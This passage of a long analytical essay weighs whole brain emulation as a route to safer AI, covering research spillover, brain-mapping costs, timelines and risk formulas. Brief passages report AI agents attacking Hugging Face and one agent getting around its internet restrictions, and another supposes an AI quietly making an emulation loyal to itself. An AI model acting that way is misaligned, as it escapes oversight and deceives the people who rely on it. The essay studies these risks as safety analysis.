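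This works only if the first race is close. If emulation would otherwise arrive 15 years after neuromorphic AI, with the same standard deviation of 5 years, the push raises emulation's chance of arriving first from about 0.1% to 0.5%. A large gap seems more likely, since neuromorphic AI can use partial models and emulation needs a complete one. Probes that could record synapses changing in a living brain would also be ideal for discovering how the brain learns, which AI developers would most like to know.

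### The case that only complete success helps

The 2026 essay against emulation research, mentioned in the first section, develops this worry into a general argument. Its author thinks a true emulation of a person would be worth the risk, because that person might be able to protect humanity from dangerous AI. But the author also thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems involved would do harm, and that a programme that made real progress would most likely end up in that range.

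One reason is that the parts of the problem vary widely in difficulty. Electrical signals are easier to measure than changes in gene activity, common cell types are easier to study than rare ones, and a process that takes a second is easier to observe than one that takes a week. Researchers would solve the easy parts first and could then spend decades on the rest.

Another reason is that a brain model probably needs fewer parts to be useful than to be humane. A model without a normal sense of guilt could still be good at mathematics. Training a model to fill gaps in the data would also tend to make it more capable without making it much more human.

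The author compares this to the history of AI safety research. Some people who wanted to make AI safe had to study how intelligence works, and others used their published work to build more capable AI.

The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let $p$ be the chance that a programme produces a complete emulation in time to help, and $q$ the chance that it produces useful partial models and then stalls. Let $B$ be the benefit of a complete emulation and $H$ the harm from spillover. Even a successful programme produces partial models along the way, so it does more good than harm only if

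$$pB > (p+q)H, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p}{p+q} > \frac{H}{B}.$$

If the harm is a tenth as large as the benefit, more than one in ten of the programmes that produce dangerous partial models must go on to emulate a person for the research to do more good than harm. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either ratio. The slow progress on emulating the roundworm suggests that few of these programmes would get that far, which supports the author's argument, but the size of the harm relative to the benefit depends on how much AI developers would gain from partial models. The author also admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience and not having looked very hard for a plan that avoids the problem.

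### Whether a project could avoid spillover

Secrecy is one obvious remedy, but the author doubts that it could be kept for long enough. A single well-funded project could do all the research itself and publish nothing until it had emulated a person. But it would need thousands of people, from microscope technicians to programmers, and some of them would change jobs. Even a rumour that the method worked could make others try it. The project would probably have to keep its secrets for decades. The Manhattan Project lasted only a few years and had wartime security, and Soviet spies still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb.

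Another idea is to copy the brain without understanding it, as Hanson suggested in 1994 when he compared uploading to porting software. Researchers couldn't reveal how the cortex works if they never learned it. But the brain has too much detail to copy in full, and each proposal for making emulation practical involves working out which details matter. A team that could copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, and would almost certainly do that first.

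Defenders of emulation can reply that having a copy of something is different from understanding it. Researchers can already read every number inside a language model, and this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence, so there is good reason to doubt that brain data would quickly yield one. But emulation research could still speed up AI, because developers don't need a theory to use its results. They can put a piece of copied cortex into a larger network, train the whole network, and keep the piece if it works.

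A third plan is to model only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slower processes behind learning. This would probably keep the most dangerous knowledge from AI developers. But the emulation would have fixed synapses, and the essay's author expects it to be about as useful as a modern language model. Some people hope to organise many copies that each run for half a minute into something like Christiano's HCH, but each hour of emulated thought would cost \$8,000, far more than using a language model.

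Starting with animals doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone else could use parts of an animal emulation to build dangerous AI. That risk remains even if supporters are right that an emulated mouse wouldn't become a superintelligence however long it ran, and that even a chimpanzee that somehow became one might be kinder than a language model that did.

### Mapping innate drives instead of learning

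Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motives, mostly agrees that a project to emulate a whole person would do more harm than good, though he holds this view weakly. But he objects to treating all brain research alike, and he supports *connectomics*, the mapping of the brain's wiring.

Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that the main danger is that someone will understand it well enough to run something similar on a computer. People's innate drives come from a different part of the brain, which he calls the Steering Subsystem. It includes the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, and consists of a few thousand groups of neurons with specialised jobs, such as tracking loneliness. If researchers knew how these groups produce compassion, they might be able to give an AI something similar.

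Neuroscientists carefully work out the role of about ten of these groups a year, by his estimate. If there are 3,000, studying them all would take 300 years. A complete wiring map would show which groups are connected and help researchers choose the most important ones to study, though it wouldn't reveal what each group does.

Byrnes expects such a map to reveal little new about the cortex. The cortex's wiring repeats similar patterns, and thousands of smaller studies have already examined them in detail. A map also captures only one moment, so it might show some of what an animal knows but not how it learns. Knowledge of innate drives is different because developers can build a powerful AI without knowing why people are kind. They therefore have little reason to study this, and the work may never happen unless people concerned about safety do it.

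The essay's author is less confident that anyone can separate safe from dangerous research. A map of the whole brain would include the cortex, and publishing it would probably make partial emulations easier to build. Safety researchers have often said that their work would speed up AI only slightly and help safety a lot, and the author thinks they and their funders have a poor record of judging this. Byrnes answers that past mistakes are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically but not to reject them all. He would accept a small risk of speeding up AI if the gain for safety were large enough.

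They also have different priorities. The author mainly wants to delay powerful AI, and doubts that anyone will learn to align it in time. Byrnes doesn't expect people to delay it forever, so he wants research that could make it safer when it comes.

Byrnes seems to have the better argument about wiring maps, because he explains what AI developers could and couldn't learn from them. But his argument doesn't help the emulation strategy much, because a useful copy of Ruth has to learn. The copy's makers would need to know how her cortex changes with experience, which is the knowledge Byrnes most wants to keep from AI developers. His preferred project is a way of making other AI safer, and even that depends on future AI being enough like a brain to use human drives. It isn't clear how anyone would build those drives into a language model.

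### What neuroscience has contributed to AI

The sceptical memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the danger much lower. It estimates that spending \$100 million on emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by about a day. Its calculation multiplies two fractions:

$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \text{ days} \approx 0.8 \text{ days}.$$

The 3% is neuroscience's share of the credit for progress in AI. The 7% is the ratio of the \$100 million to a year's worldwide spending on the kinds of neuroscience most relevant to AI, which the memo puts at \$1 billion to \$2 billion. Lower and higher guesses for the two fractions give a range of 0.2 to 4 days.

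The estimate of 3% comes mostly from history. The idea of an artificial neural network came from biology, but developers have since taken little from the brain. The strongest example of borrowing is the convolutional network, a type of image-recognition system, but it reuses the same connection strengths across the whole image, which a brain can't do. Temporal-difference learning, a way of learning from predicted rewards, resembles the behaviour of dopamine neurons, but the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed it from psychology and mathematics nearly a decade before neuroscientists published the dopamine result in 1997. By the memo's generous count, neuroscience deserves about 20% of the credit for major advances over the whole history of neural networks, 5% over the past 15 years, and almost none over the past five.

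The memo also considers a sudden breakthrough. If there is a 20% chance each decade that neuroscience reveals something that speeds up AI by five years, the average speedup is one year per decade, or 10%. Using 10% instead of 3%, the same \$100 million would speed up AI by about two and a half days.

These figures are rough and come from an appendix that Claude mostly wrote. A more important limitation is that the calculation treats emulation research like average neuroscience. The essay's author agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but attributes this to neuroscientists not yet understanding enough to be useful to AI. This explanation is plausible, though a little too convenient, since it would fit almost any record of failure. If it's right, the past is weak evidence about what would happen once someone had a working model of how the cortex learns.

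The memo's estimate also covers only a small programme. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, \$10 billion would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks. If emulation research were also ten times as useful to AI developers as average neuroscience, \$10 billion would bring AI forward by more than two years. The estimate and the essay are therefore compatible. A \$100 million grant would probably do little harm, mainly because it would probably make little progress towards emulating a person, but a programme large enough to succeed could do much more harm.

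### Flourish, and whether spillover still matters

The essay's author gives the example of Flourish, a company said to have \$500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) gives the same amount, citing Wired, and says that the company was valued at \$2.5 billion and that Bezos provided about a fifth of the money. The article describes Flourish's goal as brain-inspired AI that needs much less power than language models. Flourish claims that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information. The evidence that the company is looking for a single "core algorithm" is weaker, and comes from a remark that the essay's author attributes to one of its neuroscientists.

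The memo's formula gives about four days for \$500 million. That is probably too low if the company's ideas work, because its staff will try to turn whatever they learn about the brain into AI. They would also have good reason to use any partial models that an emulation project published. But if Flourish is likely to discover how the cortex learns even without an emulation project, such a project adds less danger. The essay's author accepts that if a company had already made this discovery but hadn't yet built a dangerous AI with it, racing to emulate a person could be worthwhile.

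Supporters of emulation also argue that spillover matters less now because AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. The essay argues in response that the strategy assumes an emulation could do something existing AI can't, and that other people could copy that ability once it was in a computer. This response isn't entirely fair, because Ruth's emulation could be valuable because people trusted her, even if she was no more capable than a language model.

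Brains still have some advantages that AI developers would like to copy. A teenager has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train large language models on trillions. If the cortex's learning algorithm explains much of that difference, the algorithm could matter a great deal even to companies that are already far ahead.

Any speed-up from emulation research would matter most if governments had stopped or slowed other AI development. According to the memo, emulation is likely to be useful only under a global moratorium, because otherwise other AI would overtake it. But during a moratorium, a discovery about how brains learn could be the largest advance anyone made, and it might let a small group build a powerful AI with less hardware than inspectors were looking for. Governments could allow research on innate drives and restrict research on how the cortex learns, but that restriction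 would also stop anyone from finishing an emulation.

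## Whether emulation could arrive in time

Emulation could come before dangerous AI in two ways. Neuroscientists could finish first, or governments could halt the development of more powerful AI and use existing AI to build emulations during the halt. Either way, whether emulation arrives in time depends on how much work remains and how much of that work is limited by the speed of chemical and biological processes.

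### Progress in small animals

Researchers have made complete wiring maps only of small animals. Google and its partners published the largest in September 2026, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which has about 166,700 neurons according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the whole. A similar piece of human brain is 0.00007% of the whole, and reviewers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, according to Schons et al.

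Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. Mapping one neuron cost about \$16,500 in the original worm project and about \$100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, and Zanichelli and colleagues project that it will cost about \$1 by 2030. Mapping all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost \$8.6 trillion at \$100 each, or \$86 billion at \$1 each.

Recording a living brain is harder. Neuroscientists can record from about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, but in a mouse they can record only about a million neurons at once, roughly 1%. The amount of data recorded per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. If the number of neurons recorded grew at that rate, it would reach the human brain's 86 billion in about 42 years. Physical limits would probably stop this growth much sooner, because light scatters in brain tissue and probes damage it.

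Schons and his co-authors propose a way to avoid recording every neuron in a human brain. Researchers would collect wiring maps, protein maps and recordings from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and use them to learn a rule that predicts what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. They could then apply the rule to a mammal's brain that nobody can fully record. However, researchers have not yet found such a rule for any animal, and one that works in a fish might not work in a human cortex.

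### The emulated fly of 2026

In early 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have emulated a whole fruit fly brain inside a simulated body. The model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Habertürk's *Meyve sineğinin beyni sanal ortamda canlandı!* reports that the virtual fly walks, grooms itself and feeds, and that its simulated senses send signals back to the brain model.

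The brain model is genuine, and a team led by Philip Shiu, now a senior scientist at Eon, published it in *Nature* in 2024. The link between the brain and the body was new, but Eon hadn't released it when The Decoder covered the claim. That link matters a lot because someone has to decide how activity in the fly's output neurons will move its virtual legs.

Programmers soon had Google's fly map playing the video game *Doom*, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that it can also play *Super Mario 64*. Flies don't play video games, so lively behaviour from a fly's wiring is weak evidence that the model works the way a fly does.

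Eon's model is also a borderline case by the field's definition of a "whole brain". It covers roughly 90% of the 140,000 or so neurons in a fly's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues require 90% in one version of their report and 95% in another. Its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn. The neurobiologist Vladimir Arkhipov points out in Vedomosti's *Ученые создали цифровую копию мозга насекомого* (2026) that its neurons are simplified, and that a mouse's behaviour is far more complex and varied than a fly's.

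Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. That is very unlikely, because nobody has a wiring map of a mouse brain, and making one would take five years even by an optimistic estimate. The estimate comes from *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Maximilian Schons, who coordinated the report on brain emulation.

The same essay describes how far the 2024 human-scale simulation is from copying a person. The researchers at Fudan University guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. They simulated only about five minutes of brain time.

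### What it would take to scan a person

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares two ways to scan a human brain. One is electron microscopy, for which technicians would cut the brain into 30 to 40 million slices. One microscope would need about 190,000 years to image them all, and enough microscopes to finish in a reasonable time would cost around \$100 billion.

The cheaper method is expansion microscopy, in which a gel swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. The best version would take one microscope 900,000 years. Other light microscopes already work 56 times faster, which would reduce this to 16,000 years and the cost of the microscopes to about \$4 billion. But they don't yet show enough detail to trace every connection, so this estimate assumes that someone will combine their speed with the detail of the slower microscope.

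People also have to check the work of the software that traces neurons through the images. In the human sample, reviewers spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron, a rate at which a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Better software has made checking much faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a mouse's wiring map would cost \$7 billion to \$21 billion and that the whole map could take 17 years. Schons now estimates that the whole mouse map would cost about \$100 million. He credits expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google tool called PATHFINDER that can check 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. Even at that speed, a human brain would take about 18 billion hours.

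### Forecasts for emulation and for AI

The memo quotes Schons's own forecast. If researchers first succeed in emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about \$1 billion, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

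The memo suggests that Schons may be imagining a generic human brain with fixed synapses, which would be no use as a safe AI. This is only partly fair, because his essay says that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring caused by the brain's activity. But he doesn't forecast a copy that keeps a particular person's character, which would probably take longer. Schons became interested in emulation mainly as a way to reduce the risks of AI, but he writes in Asimov Press that he is now less certain it would help, because AI is developing so fast.

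Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, is less optimistic about the date. His median estimate for when the technology will first be available is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an undated explainer.

Forecasts for AI vary even more, partly because they describe different events. Some developers expect AI to take over much of AI research within a few years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was roughly a 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and a more demanding kind of general AI in October 2032.

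The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives a much later date. Its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expects it in 2047. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The median expert's figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

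Even if that forecast is right, emulation could come too late. An AI that excelled at AI research and hacking could be dangerous even if it was mediocre at accounting. The deadline for emulation is therefore probably earlier than the institute's date.

To compare the two sets of forecasts, suppose the date of the first human emulation follows a bell curve centred on Sandberg's 2064, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Emulation would then have about an 18% chance of arriving by 2050 but only a 2% chance by 2032. The standard deviation is a guess, but the general result doesn't depend on it much. Without a halt, emulation has a reasonable chance of coming first only if AI progress slows a lot or emulation progress speeds up a lot.

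### What more money could speed up

The most ambitious plan to speed up emulation came from the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), who presented it at Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The 2024 workshop's estimate of at least ten years for a full emulation is similarly optimistic.

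*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion between Dalrymple, Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, explains why Dalrymple thinks a scan can ignore most of the brain's chemistry. People react in a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so all other signalling must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across cell membranes. A scan therefore needs to capture the membranes and synapses, including the proteins that control how electricity flows through them.

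Membrane proteins are the main obstacle. There are probably dozens of importantly different kinds, and a scan would have to tell them apart. To make that possible, chemists would have to repeatedly wash one set of coloured labels out of the tissue and add another, or build labels that each carry several colours. Dalrymple put the chance that the proteins would block the plan at about 70%.

His argument works well for thinking but is much weaker for the update rules, because slow chemistry has plenty of time to affect changes that take hours or days. The discussion also raises a doubt about glia, brain cells that aren't neurons but affect how synapses change. Dalrymple thought there was about a 30% chance that they would be a problem too.

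Money is most useful for imaging, because thousands of microscopes can work on different pieces of the same brain. If the faster microscopes become sharp enough and cost \$50,000 to \$100,000 each in parts, as the memo estimates for mass production, the trade-off looks like this:

| Time spent imaging | Microscopes needed | Cost of parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 16,000 | \$0.8–1.6 billion |
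| Three months | 64,000 | \$3.2–6.4 billion |
| One month | 192,000 | \$10–19 billion |

Manufacturers currently make a few hundred of these research microscopes a year, so someone would have to build factories first. A one-year scan would also need 1,000 to 2,000 lab workers to prepare about 1.2 million blocks of tissue.

X-rays might avoid much of this work because they can image thick pieces of tissue. Dalrymple's plan relies on expansion microscopy, but he regards X-rays as a much faster alternative if the size of a synapse turns out to reveal enough about how it works. Another participant in the discussion cites researcher Logan Collins's estimate that a particle accelerator could scan a human brain in about a year. According to the memo, the scan would take millions of years at the speeds demonstrated so far. The two figures are compatible because Collins's is a projection, but the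 gap between them shows how much development remains. X-rays also can't distinguish many kinds of protein.

Other steps would take time regardless of funding. Chemical preparation takes several weeks. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before technicians can use them to study the update rules. For each measurement, technicians would stimulate a neuron, wait, preserve it, and examine what had changed. Preserving a neuron kills it, so they can measure each one only once. A million measurements would cost about \$100 million, and a hundred million would cost \$5 billion to \$10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough, because the full update rules haven't been worked out for even one type of neuron.

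AI has helped to trace neurons since 2017. Dalrymple expects modelling their activity to be the next easiest part of the work to speed up, followed by designing better imaging methods. He thinks running and repairing a huge fleet of microscopes would be the hardest part to automate. Another participant worried that when a simulation disagrees with real tissue, AI assistants could quickly check the software and data for errors but might miss that the researchers had forgotten to measure something. The team could then keep adjusting the model until it fitted for the wrong reasons.

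Dalrymple suggests checking for this with organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a lab. Researchers could record a living organoid's activity, then scan it and see whether a simulation built from the scan behaved the same way. This is a sensible early test because it covers the whole process cheaply. But an organoid performs no tasks and has no memories, so the test would provide little evidence about whether a copied person was still kind.

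Spending on emulation is tiny compared with the task, at a few tens of millions of dollars a year according to the memo. Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers could emulate a brain of under a million neurons within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less, but that a human emulation would need more than \$10 billion from a coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project. The memo says that spending hundreds of billions, as companies do on AI, would bring the date forward, but a field with fewer than 500 people can't use that much money at once. It also predicts that extra funding would make almost no difference if human-level AI arrives within five years.

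### Building emulations during a halt

The other route is to let AI come first and then stop. The memo considers what would happen if people used AI at or above human level to build emulations as quickly as possible. The AI would do the software work and choose the best experiments, but three physical jobs would still have to happen one after another.

| Job | What it involves | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
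| Functionalization | Grow neurons, measure how they change, and test the resulting rules on a new batch | 3–12 |
| Mouse tests | Scan a mouse, run its emulation, and compare its behaviour with the animal's | 2–4 |
| Human scan | Prepare the brain, image it, and rebuild the wiring | 2–4 |
| Total | | 7–20 |

Functionalization takes three to six months if two batches of neurons are enough, and up to a year if researchers need three or four. The memo gives a very optimistic total of about six months, which would require around \$10 billion of equipment and everything working the first time. Its more realistic estimate is more than a year.

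Even a year seems too short to produce a safe emulation. If each mouse test takes three months and has a one-in-three chance of success, the first success will take nine months on average, and researchers might then want to test monkeys. That leaves no time to check whether the emulated person has changed. Some of the Parkinson's patients described earlier took years to develop compulsive behaviour. At 5 times human speed, watching an emulation for five years of its own life would take another year.

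Relying on AI to do the work also raises a problem of trust. If people trust the AI enough to let it design a person's update rules, they may not need an emulation, because they could ask the AI to help with safety directly. If they don't trust it, they would have to check that it hadn't made the emulation loyal to the AI or easy to manipulate. They could limit this risk by using AI only for jobs they can check, such as tracing neurons. But that would slow the work, and the schedule assumes AI good enough to remove nearly every delay that isn't physical.

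### What a head start would be worth

People could shorten the wait by doing some of the research before advanced AI arrives. The memo estimates how valuable this would be by assuming that the halt has the same chance $h$ of collapsing each month, so the chance that it lasts at least $T$ months is $e^{-hT}$.

Suppose emulations take $T$ months to build with the earlier research and $T + \Delta$ months without it. The earlier research makes the difference only if the halt collapses between those two dates, and the chance of that is

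$$e^{-hT} - e^{-h(T+\Delta)} \approx h\Delta\, e^{-hT}.$$

This is small if $h$ is very low, because the halt would probably last long enough anyway. It is also small if $h$ is very high, because the halt would probably collapse before the emulations were ready in either case. The best value for $h$ is $1/T$, which means that the halt lasts $T$ months on average. The chance is then

$$\frac{\Delta}{eT}.$$

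On the memo's assumption that a \$100 million programme would save 0.3 months of a 12-month project, the programme could raise the chance of success by at most $0.3/(2.718 \times 12)$, or about 0.9 percentage points.

| Average length of the halt | Chance it lasts 12 months | Extra chance of success from saving 0.3 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
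| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

The memo uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure, since the halt is unlikely to be exactly the best length. It multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful, a 10% chance that a halt would be possible in that case, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if the emulations arrived in time. By this estimate, \$100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

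The mathematics is right, but the inputs are mostly guesses. The saving of 0.3 months is especially uncertain. In the memo's estimate, all emulation research over the next five years would save only one month, because advanced AI could quickly redo most of it. A \$100 million programme would contribute 30% of that saving. But AI can't make neurons mature faster, so experiments completed in advance could save more time than estimated. If they saved three months out of twelve, the formula would give about 9% instead of 0.9%. That would require researchers to measure the right things, and without working update rules they might not know what those were.

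Assuming a constant chance of collapse is also questionable, because a treaty might have a fixed end date. Suppose a halt will last 12 months and the project is expected to take 12 months, with a standard deviation of 4. Finishing 0.3 months sooner would then raise the chance of success by about 3 percentage points, three times the memo's maximum. Visible progress could also persuade governments to extend the halt.

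Other corrections lower the estimated value of early research. The emulations have to do something useful before the halt ends, so $T$ should include their working time. If testing them and letting them do safety research took another two years, $T$ would be 36 months and the maximum would fall to about 0.3%. A weaker AI would also lengthen the project, but early research might then save more months because the AI could redo less of it. The formula depends only on the ratio of $\Delta$ to $T$, so cutting one month from a one-year project is worth the same as cutting five months from a five-year project.

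With the treaty's 3%, a 30% chance that a halt is possible, and the memo's other figures unchanged, the same \$100 million would reduce the risk by 90 in a million, thirty times the original estimate. Because the result depends so heavily on these choices, the calculation is more useful for showing what to investigate than for deciding whether to fund the research. It does give fairly strong support to the claim that early research won't matter unless a halt is likely to last about as long as the project.

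### Whether such a halt is plausible

The idea of slowing AI down became much more respectable in 2026. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

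Companies also paused some of their own work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Before 2026, many people would have doubted that a leading company would do this, so these pauses are some evidence that a frightening incident could lead to a longer halt.

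But pacing AI is very different from stopping it for a year or more. If halts last a month on average and have a constant chance of collapse, about one in 160,000 would last a year. A company that stops alone can also resume whenever it likes, and its rivals needn't stop. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

Governments would have to enforce a longer halt, and the American government doesn't want one. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the safety accord he signed with six technology companies that month is voluntary. China would have to take part too. The two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. This could eventually help them negotiate a halt, but it is far short of one. The memo's 10%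 estimate therefore doesn't seem obviously too low, though another serious incident could quickly change the estimate.

A halt would also have to allow the work that emulation needs. OpenAI's September pause covered training as well as running its most capable models with access to tools, and those models would design the experiments and trace the neurons. An emulation would then need thousands of the chips that AI companies use for training. Inspectors would have to let one project run powerful AI on a huge computer while forbidding everyone else to do so, and rival governments would have to believe that the project was only copying a brain.

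## Comparing the total risk with and without emulation first

Even if emulation arrives in time, the copies are faithful, and the first emulated people are as decent as their originals, someone could still build powerful de novo AI afterwards. Emulated researchers might build it sooner than biological ones would have. The world would then have to survive the arrival of both emulations and de novo AI.

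### Why emulation would not replace AI

Bostrom (2014) bases this argument in *Superintelligence* on the expectation that mature AI will be more powerful than emulations and will make them obsolete, except as a way to preserve particular people. Emulations wouldn't make AI obsolete, so if emulation came first, people would still face the danger from AI. If AI came first and went well, it could help people introduce emulation safely. Bostrom also thinks superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the other way around.

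Salamon says that a world with emulations is "not a stable state", but she says the same of the world today. She thinks both can lead to human extinction, totalitarianism, or an *intelligence explosion* (rapid growth in machine intelligence), which people may or may not control. A world that reaches one of these outcomes stays there. Emulation is therefore worth pursuing if passing through it makes a good outcome more likely, and she thinks it probably does. She also mentions that emulations might somehow end AI research permanently, which would prevent the later transition.

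### A formula for the two paths

Let $A$ be the chance that going directly to powerful AI causes a catastrophe. Let $E$ be the chance that the arrival of emulations causes one, and $B$ the chance that AI causes one later, if the world has survived the arrival of emulations. The total risk with emulation first is

$$E + (1-E)B.$$

Take $A = 0.20$, $E = 0.05$ and $B = 0.12$. These numbers are only illustrative. The risk with emulation first is then

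$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.12 = 0.164,$$

compared with 0.20 for going directly to AI. Emulations make the AI transition 8 percentage points safer in this example, but their own risk uses up more than half of that gain.

Emulation first is safer only if

$$B < \frac{A-E}{1-E},$$

which is about 0.158 here. Emulations would therefore have to reduce the risk from AI by at least 21%. If $A$ were only 0.10, they would have to reduce it by 47%, but if $A$ were 0.50, a 5% reduction would be enough. This is why Bostrom concludes that the emulation path is attractive only to someone who is quite pessimistic about biological people's ability to handle AI. He thinks that emulations would probably lower the risk of the AI transition, but finds it very unclear whether they would lower the total.

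### Whether emulations would make AI safer

Eth expects the move from emulation to de novo AI to be much more dangerous than the arrival of emulation. If so, the case for emulation depends mostly on how much lower $B$ is than $A$.

One reason to expect a low $B$ is that fast emulations would get extra thinking time from a short lead. In Bostrom's example, emulations running at 100,000 times human speed get 50,000 years of thinking time from a six-month lead. At 5 times human speed, which current chips might allow, they would get two and a half years. Bostrom also suggests that a new AI would outmatch fast and numerous emulations by less than it would outmatch biological people, but he gives this little weight because the gap could still be wide.

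But faster work by emulations would help only if it sped up safety research more than AI development, either because they chose to favour safety or because their abilities suited it better. Bostrom imagines a device that speeds up everything, and points out that it would change only the dates of events. Similarly, emulations who sped up AI development and safety research equally would reach dangerous AI sooner and no better prepared.

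Bostrom thought greater intelligence would favour safety research, because safety research depends heavily on theory and foresight, whereas building AI requires many experiments. If safety research is 99% thinking and AI development is 80% thinking, the formula used earlier for emulated researchers implies that running at 1,000 times human speed would make safety research 91 times faster and AI development 5 times faster. At 5 times human speed, the figures would be 4.8 and 2.8, a much smaller advantage. The argument has also weakened since 2014, because much safety research now consists of training and testing models. If it requires as many experiments as AI development does, the advantage disappears.

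Eth adds that emulations could give an AI much more human feedback to learn from. Engineers could also connect an AI to an emulated brain more easily than to a living one, so that a person's wishes would guide the AI directly. But he warns that the competitive economy Hanson describes could lead companies to treat safeguards as luxuries. Emulation might also make neuromorphic AI easier to build, though Eth hopes clever emulations would avoid building it.

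A single value for $B$ can hide a lot of risk from emulations that seem trustworthy but aren't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the emulations' values are subtly wrong, in which case the risk from AI is 40%, and that the risk is otherwise 9%. The average risk is about 12%, and a third of it comes from the possibility that the emulations' values are wrong.

### Adding the chance that the attempt goes wrong

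People can't simply choose to have emulation first; they can only fund research and hope. To put the first section's calculation of such an attempt in terms of risk, let $s$ be the chance that the attempt makes emulation come first when AI otherwise would have, and $n$ the chance that it makes neuromorphic AI come first instead. If the total risk with neuromorphic AI first is $N$, and the attempt otherwise changes nothing, the risk becomes

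$$s\,[E+(1-E)B] + nN + (1-s-n)A.$$

The attempt therefore changes the risk by

$$n(N-A) - s\,\bigl(A-[E+(1-E)B]\bigr).$$

With an illustrative $N$ of 0.30, this is $0.10n - 0.036s$, so the attempt lowers the risk only if $s$ is more than about 2.8 times $n$. If $s$ is 0.05, the attempt raises the risk when $n$ is above about 0.018.

Bostrom gives the same warning about neuromorphic AI, but without numbers. He also points out that if emulation were going to come first anyway ($s = 0$ in the formula), speeding it up would only leave less time to prepare.

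The attempt changes the total risk only slightly, even under favorable assumptions. With $s = 0.05$ and no chance of producing neuromorphic AI ($n = 0$), it lowers the risk from 20% to 19.82%. If $n$ is also 0.05, the attempt raises the risk from 20% to 20.32%.

### How the answer changes with each input

The table changes one input at a time from the illustrative values, except in the rows for $A$. In those rows, $B$ and $N$ change in proportion to $A$, because a world that handles AI badly would probably do so on every path.

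| Change | Risk with emulation first | The attempt lowers risk if $s$ is more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.4% | 2.8 times $n$ |
| $E = 0.01$ | 12.9% | 1.4 times $n$ |
| $E = 0.08$ | 19.0% | 10.4 times $n$ |
| $B = 0.06$ | 10.7% | 1.1 times $n$ |
| $B = 0.14$ | 18.3% | 5.9 times $n$ |
| $N = 0.22$ | 16.4% | 0.6 times $n$ |
| $N = 0.50$ | 16.4% | 8.3 times $n$ |
| $A = 0.40$, $B$ and $N$ doubled | 27.8% | 1.6 times $n$ |
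| $A = 0.10$, $B$ and $N$ halved | 10.7% | never |

In the last row, emulation first is more dangerous than going directly to AI, so even a successful attempt does harm. This is also true at the original value of $A$ if $E$ rises above about 0.09 or $B$ rises above about 0.158.

The result is also sensitive to small errors in several inputs at once. Raising $E$ to 0.08 and $B$ to 0.13 removes almost all the advantage of emulation first, and nobody can estimate either number that precisely. *Superintelligence 27* raises a related concern that the many detailed lines of reasoning in Bostrom's chapter may be brittle.

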